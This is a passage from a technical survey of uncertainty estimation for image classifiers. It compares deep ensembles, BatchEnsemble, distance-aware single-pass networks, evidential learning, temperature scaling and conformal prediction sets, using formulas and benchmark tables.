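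The figures from the Ovadia study allow a rough check of this objection. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling alone closed 87% of the gap in median ECE between the ordinary network and the ensemble, and 61% of the gap at the upper quartile. On ImageNet it closed 43% at the median and 32% at the upper quartile. Temperature scaling can therefore account for most of the ensemble's lead in ECE on the easy dataset under typical corruption, but much less of it on the hard dataset under heavy corruption. It closed only 26% of the median gap on CIFAR-10 in Brier score, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. A fully fair test would also rescale the ensemble, which could extend its lead only if the scaling constant suited the shifted images.

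The second objection is that an ensemble of five uses five times the computation of one network, and a developer could use that computation to train one larger network instead. Abe and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 and questioned whether the full ensemble was necessary. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, they found that much of the benefit could be obtained with less computation. Ovadia and colleagues had tried something similar by doubling the number of filters in every layer, and the wider network was no better than the original under medium or heavy corruption. But doubling the filters makes a typical layer only about four times as large, and the ensemble had ten members. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate increase in width doesn't help calibration, but not that ensembles outperform a single network that uses the same computation.

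Researchers dispute whether disagreement among an ensemble's members gives a user any information that the confidence of a single network using the same total computation would not. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues suggests that it does for very unfamiliar images, but it compared an ensemble with one network the size of a single member, so the ensemble used several times the computation. Ensembles also have the practical advantage that their members can train in parallel on separate machines, and a developer can add one later without retraining the others. However, there is also evidence that members disagree less as models grow, which would weaken the case for ensembles of large models, which require the most computation.

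### Cheap imitations

To reduce the computation needed for training, researchers have looked for ways to get an ensemble from roughly one training run. Snapshot ensembles repeatedly raise and lower the size of the training steps during a single run and save a copy of the network each time the steps are smallest, so all the copies share one random start. Training takes no more computation than usual, but storing the copies and predicting with them takes as much memory and computation as a real ensemble. Fort and colleagues tested a sampling method that uses the same cyclical schedule and found its networks reasonably varied, but significantly less so than separately trained ones.

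Another approach shares the early layers, or trunk, among all members and gives each member its own later layers. If the trunk accounts for 80% of the computation, five members require $0.8 + 5 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ times the computation of one network, compared with 5 times for a full ensemble. The members' predictions can then differ only in how they use the trunk's features. If the trunk maps a hyena and a dog to the same features, no member can distinguish them. The last-layer methods in the Ovadia study share every layer but the last, and on CIFAR-10 they were hardly better calibrated than an ordinary network.

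BatchEnsemble shares nearly everything. Each layer has one weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ has two small vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, that rescale its rows and columns:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a layer with $p$ inputs and $q$ outputs, each member adds $p + q$ numbers instead of $pq$ (*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, 2026). In a 512 by 512 layer, four members add 4,096 numbers to the 262,144 they share, an increase of 1.6%, while a deep ensemble of four would store over a million. The members can also process an image together in one batch.

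The saving comes at the price of freedom. A member can make all the connections into or out of a unit stronger or weaker together, but it can't change one connection and leave the rest alone. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, proved that the combinations of weights BatchEnsemble can reach form a vanishingly small part of those open to a deep ensemble. That alone wouldn't rule out useful disagreement, since a small part of an enormous space may still contain very different networks. They therefore trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each method and measured the results:

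| | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| ECE, clean images | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| ECE, heaviest corruption | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
| Disagreement on house numbers (Jensen-Shannon) | n/a | 0.122 | 0.277 | 0.010 |

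BatchEnsemble's results were close to the single network's in every row of the table, and its members barely disagreed even about pictures that fit none of their classes. In the same table, the deep ensemble's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average under the heaviest corruption.

Zamyatin and colleagues tested how similar the members were by training a small three-layer network with four members on MNIST. The members gave the same answer on almost every image, whether clean, corrupted or from another dataset. Their weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1, whereas the members of a deep ensemble differed in both weights and answers. Gillis and Trappenberg's explanation is that all members update the same shared matrix during training, and this common signal overwhelms the small differences between their vectors.

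The original BatchEnsemble paper of 2020 reported better results, but its networks were wider and deeper, and trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 in the study by Zamyatin and colleagues. They attribute much of the discrepancy to this difference in scale, and they haven't tested whether the members of larger BatchEnsembles really disagree. The 2020 paper didn't measure disagreement, so its better accuracy could have come from larger networks alone. Measuring disagreement takes little extra work, since each member's predictions are available before averaging.

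## Uncertainty from a single forward pass

Even an efficient ensemble has to run every member on every input. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) timed one network at 3.9 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and an ensemble of ten at 38.1. A camera running at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, so the ensemble would fall behind on that hardware. The ensemble also needs ten sets of weights in memory, which is a problem on a phone.

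Single-pass methods estimate uncertainty by running one network once. Distance-aware networks estimate how far an input lies from the training data. Evidential networks output a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities.

### Distance and feature collapse

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer turns the features into logits. The classifier's confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes, so it confidently labels a hyena a dog if the hyena's features lie far on the "dog" side. Ensembles can have the same fault. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Its members all learned nearly the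 same boundary, so the ensemble was uncertain along that boundary and confident everywhere else.

Liu and colleagues worked out what a classifier should do instead if it wants the best score in the worst case. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ comes from the familiar domain, and $K$ the number of classes. For the Brier score and several others, the best prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - \pi(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

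If a cat-and-dog classifier gives a hyena a 0.95 probability of being a dog, but $\pi$ is only 0.2, the predicted probability of a dog should be $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.59$.

Estimating $\pi$ requires a useful measure of distance. Pixel distance is a poor choice because shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels. Distance between features works better, unless the network maps unlike inputs to nearly the same features, which is called feature collapse. Ordinary training encourages collapse because it rewards the network only for separating the known classes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. A network can classify perfectly while ignoring $x_2$, and will then treat an input with $x_2 = 1{,}000$ as normal. The training data do not determine whether ignoring $x_2$ is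 correct. It would be if $x_2$ were the temperature on a distant planet, but a doctor would want a warning if it were a medical measurement.

Distance-aware methods try to keep the feature map $h$ within two bounds:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x')$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound prevents a tiny change in the image from causing a large change in the features. Spectral normalization enforces both bounds in residual networks, where each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$ and outputs $x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha$ below 1, then two inputs at distance 1 produce outputs between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$ apart. During training, spectral normalization estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that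 factor exceeds a set limit.

The guarantee weakens with depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance of 1 to 0.001 or stretch it to 58. A very strict limit would push the blocks toward copying their input, which hurts accuracy. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) therefore aims to preserve distances only approximately and tunes the limit.

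### Centroids, Gaussian processes and densities

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with one centroid per class. The centroid $e_c$ is a moving average of that class's training features. For an image with features $f(x)$, the network computes

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

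where $W_c$ is a learned matrix and $n$ the number of coordinates in a centroid. The class with the largest $K_c$ is the prediction, and that value is the confidence. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a mean squared distance of 0.01 gives a confidence of 0.61, and 0.09 gives 0.01. All the values can be near zero at once, so DUQ can reject every class, which softmax cannot do.

DUQ resists collapse with a gradient penalty, $\lambda\bigl(\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \rVert^2 - 1\bigr)^2$, which raises the loss if the output responds too little or too much to small changes in the image. DUQ separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without it, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty helps speculative, because it acts only in the direction of the gradient and the network could still collapse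 other directions.

The penalty also makes training slow. One pass through the data took 103 seconds, compared with 105 for an ensemble of five. At prediction time, DUQ is about four times faster than the ensemble. DUQ is also hard to scale, and *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it failed to train properly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the penalty. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead replaces the penalty with a network that satisfies both bounds by construction.

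SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), from Liu and colleagues, replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The correlation between a function's values at two feature vectors $h$ and $h'$ is $\exp(-\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 / 2)$, which falls toward zero as the vectors move apart. Each training example therefore constrains the function nearby but has almost no effect far away. With a single noise-free example, the variance at distance $d$ from it is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and almost 1 at 3.

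An exact Gaussian process would need a matrix with a row and a column for every training image. SNGP approximates it with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features, combined by trainable weights. A Laplace approximation, computed in the final pass through the training data, gives the covariance $\Sigma$ of those weights. For a new image with cosine values $\phi$, the variance is $v = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$. The 2022 version divides every logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}$, so high variance flattens the probabilities, like a separate temperature for each image. Far from the data, the logits also shrink toward zero, so the prediction approaches equal probabilities. SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image in the 2020 timings.

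DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation, 2021) also puts a Gaussian process on normalized features, but it summarizes the training set with a small number of learned reference points. Liu and colleagues tested this type of Gaussian process on a one-dimensional problem and found that its predictions far from the data depended on where the reference points lay.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether a special output layer is necessary at all. Their method, DDU, trains a softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. It then runs the training images through the network once more and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. A new image with features $z$ has the density

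$$q(z) = \sum_k q(k)\, q(z \mid k)$$

where $q(k)$ is the share of training images in class $k$. Low density marks an unfamiliar image. If the density is high, the softmax entropy indicates how ambiguous the image is. DUQ mixes up these cases, because a digit halfway between two centroids is far from both and looks unfamiliar.

The density can also help decide which images to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and repeatedly added the five most uncertain. DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, the softmax baseline needed 245, and an ensemble of three needed 155 or 185, depending on the uncertainty score used.

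### Against deep ensembles

The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. For DDU, the ensemble figure is the better of two scores. ImageNet-O contains photographs of unknown classes that were chosen because they fool classifiers.

| Method | Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Single pass | Ensemble (members) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST digits | 0.955 | 0.861 (5) |
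| DUQ | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.927 | 0.933 (5) |
| SNGP, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.960 | 0.947 (10) |
| SNGP, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.914 (10) |
| SNGP, 2022 | CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.846 | 0.812 (10) |
| DDU | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.979 | 0.977 (5) |
| DDU | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.921 (5) |
| DDU | ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.594 | 0.555 (3) |

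Single-pass methods mostly match or beat the ensembles at detecting images that look very different from the training set. They do slightly worse than the ensembles when the training set is CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-100, which contains similar images. On ImageNet-O, neither approach does much better than guessing.

Each method's developers reported these results themselves, and SNGP did less well when others tested it. Mukhoti and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 and house numbers and got an AUROC of 0.940, no better than the 0.944 from plain softmax entropy.

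Ensembles still have a clear advantage in accuracy because averaging predictions corrects errors. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, an ensemble of ten was right 44.9% of the time and SNGP 41.1%, although their calibration errors were almost the same (0.047 and 0.045). With enough compute, a developer can combine the two methods. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of ten SNGPs had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.092 for the ordinary ensemble.

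The results also depend on the architecture. Mukhoti and colleagues tested VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, and did not apply spectral normalization to it. On ImageNet-O, its feature density had an AUROC of 0.517, against 0.566 for an ensemble of three VGG-16s, reversing the ranking in the table. With VGG-16, the densities of ambiguous handwritten digits also overlapped with those of pictures of clothing, while a residual network with spectral normalization separated the two.

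It is less clear how much spectral normalization contributes to this, since residual connections already counteract collapse by carrying the input forward. In the 2020 SNGP paper, adding normalization alongside the Gaussian-process layer cut the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.175 to 0.090. In the 2022 version, the same step barely changed the calibration error (0.100 to 0.099) and did not improve the AUROC on house numbers. It did help a text classifier recognize chatbot requests outside its 150 known categories, raising AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969. For image classifiers with residual connections, the evidence is therefore stronger for the distance-aware output than for normalization.

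### Evidence as an output

Sensoy and colleagues introduced evidential deep learning in 2018. An evidential network outputs a non-negative number for each class, the evidence $e_k$, often by exponentiating what would have been the logit. Adding one gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of $K$ probabilities that sum to one. With $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the predicted probabilities and the vacuity, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty here, are

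$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

More total evidence means lower vacuity, whichever classes the evidence favours. With three classes:

| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | $S$ | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | (9, 2, 1) | 12 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| (40, 40, 40) | (41, 41, 41) | 123 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02 |

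With evidence (8, 1, 0), the network favours the first class, but the total evidence is modest. With (0, 0, 0), every list of probabilities is equally plausible, which is the correct result for the hyena. I added the last row to show a familiar but completely ambiguous image. Its predicted probabilities are the same as for no evidence, and only the vacuity distinguishes the two cases.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) gives each sensor in a multi-sensor system its own evidential output. If a sensor fails, it contributes zero evidence, so the combined uncertainty rises without special handling.

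Evidential training minimizes a loss with one term that measures how poorly the prediction fits the labels and a regularizer, which is a weight $\lambda$ times the divergence of the predicted Dirichlet from the flat Dirichlet that represents no evidence. Prior networks, also from 2018, are instead trained on two sets of images, with a sharp Dirichlet as the target for familiar images and a flat one for unfamiliar images. The developer must therefore supply unfamiliar examples, and the network may not predict a flat Dirichlet for other kinds of unfamiliar image.

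Posterior networks, introduced in 2020, estimate uncertainty without training on out-of-distribution examples. For each class, they estimate the probability density of the training examples at the input's features, then multiply it by the number of training examples in that class. The product is the evidence for the class, so an input far from every class gets almost no evidence.

### What the loss cannot identify

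The main objection to evidential training is that labels carry no information about how spread out the Dirichlet should be. Suppose 70% of the images of a certain kind are cats. One network outputs a cat probability of exactly 0.7, and another puts equal weight on 0.5 and 0.9, which also average 0.7. If the loss is computed from the average probability, it is the same for both networks. If it is computed for each possible probability and then averaged, it is always lower for the first network: the expected negative log-likelihood is 0.61, compared with 0.73 for the second. This difference is the same after ten training images as after ten million, although ten images leave much more doubt about the true proportion of cats.

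*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves general versions of both results. Without a regularizer, the first type of loss has no unique best distribution, and the second type is lowest when the distribution collapses to a single point. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) finds that no loss seems to reward honest epistemic uncertainty the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, and concludes that learning such uncertainty requires a prior.

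The regularizer prevents the collapse, but then its weight sets the uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues raised this problem in 2022, according to Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, who derived the effect exactly for one common loss. If the network is flexible enough and training finds the optimum, the evidence for each class is its true probability divided by $\lambda$. The total evidence is then $1/\lambda$ for every input, and with a flat prior the vacuity is

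$$u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

With three classes, $\lambda = 1$ gives a vacuity of 0.75 and $\lambda = 0.01$ gives 0.03, however much data the network has seen. Hofman and colleagues varied the weight this much, using 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, though with a different loss, to which the formula does not apply exactly.

One defence is that the theorem covers only a perfect optimum on familiar data, so a real network may still give less evidence to images from elsewhere. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which infers the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the objection and treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic. It uses early stopping and an added reward for spread-out distributions to prevent collapse. This defence fits the finding by Jürgens and colleagues that evidential uncertainty is relative, meaning that it may rank inputs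 but its size has no fixed meaning.

Evidential methods often do poorly even at ranking inputs by uncertainty. The original evidential method averaged an AUROC of 0.752 on house numbers in four CIFAR-10 runs by Carlotti and colleagues. Evidential methods also did badly in the 2026 ImageNet ranking by Hofman and colleagues.

### Repairs based on density

The repairs take the amount of evidence from somewhere other than the loss. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adds spectral normalization and a feature density to an evidential network. Carlotti and colleagues go further and train the classifier and the density estimator separately. With $n$ training examples, their Dirichlet parameters are

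$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + n\, \hat{p}(x)\, \hat{p}(k \mid x)$$

for a flat prior, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the estimated density of training data at $x$ and $\hat{p}(k \mid x)$ the classifier's probability for class $k$. The product $n\,\hat{p}(x)$ acts as a count of similar training examples. If the classifier outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the count is 50, the parameters are (41, 6, 6), the top probability is 0.77 and the vacuity 0.06. With a count of 0.1, the top probability drops to 0.35 and the vacuity rises to 0.97. More data raises the count, so the uncertainty shrinks as epistemic uncertainty should.

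Their results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data were:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 75.4% | 0.752 | 0.759 |
| Posterior network | 81.7% | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| Density-aware evidential network | 88.8% | 0.861 | 0.832 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 95.0% | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 0.963 | 0.907 |

The other single-pass methods were also less accurate classifiers, so weaker features may explain part of their deficit. In an ablation, the new method's AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.501 without the density but stayed at 0.969 without the classifier, which shows that its ranking comes from the density. On CIFAR-10 the density consists of Gaussians fitted to the features of a wide residual network, much as in DDU. The repaired evidential network therefore detects unfamiliar images in essentially the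 same way as a distance-aware one. The Dirichlet adds a rule for turning low density into cautious class probabilities.

That rule still requires choosing how large a neighbourhood to count, because a density is an amount per unit of volume and has to be converted into a number of similar examples. The choice scales the evidence for every input, as $\lambda$ did, but it doesn't change the ranking and lets the evidence grow with the data. Carlotti and colleagues report that their results were robust to changes in the scale of the density.

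The method also needs enough data to estimate the density. Carlotti and colleagues trained it to tell galaxies from quasars by their spectra and used stars as the unfamiliar class. They had 3,000 measurements per object but few effective training examples. The method's AUROC was 0.679, compared with 0.743 for a deep ensemble.

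## Correcting confidence after training: temperature scaling and conformal prediction

Most of the methods so far change how a developer builds, trains or runs a network. A developer can also leave a trained network unchanged and correct its outputs, using labelled examples held out from training. Temperature scaling uses these examples to make the network's probabilities more or less extreme. Conformal prediction uses them to replace the single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

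### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, logits of 4, 2 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At $T = 2$, the logits shrink to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability instead. Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

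Developers choose the temperature $T$ that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on the held-out examples. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this loss is a convex function of $1/T$, which makes the best value easy to find. At that value, the average loss on the true labels equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the loss we would expect if the probabilities were correct.

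The search fails if the network classifies every held-out image correctly. Lowering the temperature then always lowers the loss, so the best temperature is zero and every answer gets a confidence of 1. This is a risk with a small held-out set. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting the temperature fall below 1, but then temperature scaling couldn't correct an underconfident network.

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017 and found that it generally did better on images than more flexible methods. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019. Matrix scaling, which replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. With only 5,000 held-out images, it overfitted and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.255. A version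 with one factor per class learned nearly the same factor for every class, so most of the miscalibration was overconfidence shared across classes. According to Mattei and Loureiro, matrix scaling can compete if it is carefully constrained, but it can change the predicted class. They prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method of this kind that never changes the predicted class.

A single temperature can't lower the confidence of wrong answers without also changing the confidence of right ones. With two classes, it keeps all images in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers doesn't change. With more classes, the order of some images can change. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a case where temperature scaling failed, and explains that rescaling redistributes probability but cannot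 create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Other methods improve calibration during training. Guo and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty on large weights kept improving calibration well after it stopped improving accuracy. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) lists mixup among the methods that help, along with distillation (training one network to match another's probabilities) and training on the probabilities that individual annotators assigned.

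The same paper points out that standard recalibration assumes one true label per image. Suppose six of ten annotators call a blurred animal a cat and four call it a dog. If the network agrees with the majority label on many such images, fitting a temperature to those labels pushes its confidence toward 1, although 0.6 would better match the annotators' split. The paper therefore fits the correction to the annotators' answers, using the trained network's stored logits. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also measures calibration against the spread of human labels and adds the Brier score because binned calibration error tends to understate the problem.

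### Are current vision models still overconfident?

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks become more overconfident as they become more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this on 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The most accurate families of the time, including the Vision Transformer, were also among the best calibrated, and they remained better calibrated than older models after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models had slightly higher calibration error on images similar to their training data, but lower calibration error on images that differed from it.

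Minderer and colleagues also compared versions of one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. More pretraining data raised accuracy without affecting calibration, so they suspected that calibration depended more on architecture than on the amount of pretraining data.

Temperature scaling also corrects the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found in the next generation of models. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, better than the Vision Transformer's 0.021 after scaling.

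Temperature scaling can worsen calibration when the data change. On the two heaviest levels of image corruption, it raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 0.018 and 0.034, because it removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of the corruption. It also worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because an older network misclassifies them, although it still improved the calibration of the older models on that dataset.

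When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on photographs of skin lesions, the older pattern returned, with calibration error rising with corruption for every architecture. They infer that ConvNeXt's robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar images. This seems to conflict with Minderer and colleagues' suspicion about architecture, but Minderer's group varied the amount of pretraining data for one model family and measured calibration on familiar images, and neither study isolated the cause.

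What a developer does after pretraining can also bring overconfidence back. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports its results on four shifted versions of ImageNet, along with two methods, TPT and TPS, that adapt the model during use without any labels:

| | Average accuracy | Average ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
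|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.2% | 0.050 | not given |
| CLIP with TPT | 59.8% | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| CLIP with TPS | 63.2% | 0.285 | 0.141 |

TPS raised accuracy by six points but made ECE more than five times as high, and temperature scaling removed only half of that increase. The paper's own correction, which raises the entropy of the adapted predictions toward that of the original model, reduced TPT's ECE to 0.056.

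Researchers are also looking for corrections that still work after the data shifts but don't require shifted examples. *TrustMix* (2026) describes one that uses only ordinary held-out images. For every network tested, it had the lowest ECE, or tied for the lowest, on the most heavily corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its gains in negative log-likelihood were less consistent, so its probabilities were not always better overall.

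### Split conformal prediction

Even a well-calibrated probability comes without a guarantee. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders introduced in the late 1990s, gives one that holds for any model and any finite amount of calibration data. It works with any score, so researchers have also applied it to text and robot planners. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

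1. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits image $x$ badly. A simple choice is one minus the network's probability for $y$.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on. These images are the calibration set.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $b$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where $b = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
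4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

With 999 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, $b = 1000 \times 0.9 = 900$, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}, and one with 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 gets {cat}.

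The guarantee assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. Images drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. The developer fixes the network and the scoring rule before looking at the calibration set, so the 999 calibration scores and the score of the new image's true label are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.

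If its rank is 900 or less, at most 899 calibration scores lie below it. It therefore doesn't exceed the 900th smallest of them, and the set contains the true label. If its rank is 901 or more, at least 900 calibration scores lie below it and the set misses the true label. The probability of a hit, called the coverage, is therefore 900/1000, or exactly 90%. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, gives the general form of this step:

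$$P\bigl(s_{\text{new}} \le \hat{q}\bigr) = \frac{b}{n+1}$$

Because of the rounding in $b$, the result lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$.

That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. A developer has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may be somewhat too low or too high. Angelopoulos and Bates report that with about 1,000 calibration images, the coverage of a single threshold typically lies between 88% and 92%. Their formula gives a standard deviation in coverage of about 1 percentage point with 999 images and 3 points with 99.

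The proof holds regardless of the network's accuracy, but the size of the sets depends on the score. If the scores were random numbers, the sets would still cover the true label 90% of the time, though on ImageNet they would have to contain about 900 of the 1,000 classes.

### Adaptive sets on ImageNet

The simple score tends to give small sets, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that it covers hard groups of images too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2020, use a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. For the image with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.67 if the true label is "cat" and 0.91 if it is "dog". The prediction set is built by adding classes from most to least likely until their total probability reaches the threshold.

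If softmax probabilities were correct, prediction sets whose probabilities total 0.90 would have 90% coverage without calibration. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tested this "naive" rule on ImageNet after temperature scaling and found that coverage was slightly below the target. APS corrected the coverage by raising the threshold, but the sets were large. With 1,000 classes, the tail of the distribution contains hundreds of tiny probabilities whose order is mostly random. True labels deep in the tail get scores near 1, and enough of them raise the threshold for every image.

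Their remedy, regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty for classes far down the list:

$$s(x,y) = \rho_x(y) + u\,\hat{\pi}_x(y) + \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\; o_x(y) - k\bigr)$$

Here $\rho_x(y)$ is the total probability of the classes ranked above $y$, $\hat{\pi}_x(y)$ is the probability of $y$, $o_x(y)$ is its rank, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths the jump from one class to the next. With $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty adds 0.10 for the 15th class. The guarantee still holds because the developer applies the same penalty during calibration.

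The next table gives average set sizes at a 10% error rate. The last column is for a fixed-size rule, which returns about the same number of top classes for every image. APS, RAPS and the fixed-size rule all covered 90% of the true labels, to within 0.1 percentage points.

| Network | Accuracy | Naive coverage | Naive size | APS size | RAPS size | Fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 88.9% | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.00 | 2.42 |
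| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 89.5% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 2.11 | 2.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 89.5% | 15.5 | 16.2 | 4.43 | 5.72 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 88.5% | 75.4 | 89.1 | 5.32 | 6.30 |

RAPS sets were about five times smaller than APS sets for ResNet-152 and almost seventeen times smaller for Inception. RAPS improved much less on the fixed-size rule, which ignores how difficult an image is.

Small sets can also hide a problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped the ResNet-152 results by the size of the set and measured the coverage in each group, with $k = 5$:

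| Classes in the set | APS ($\lambda = 0$) | RAPS, $\lambda = 0.001$ | RAPS, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 88% | 88% | 92% |
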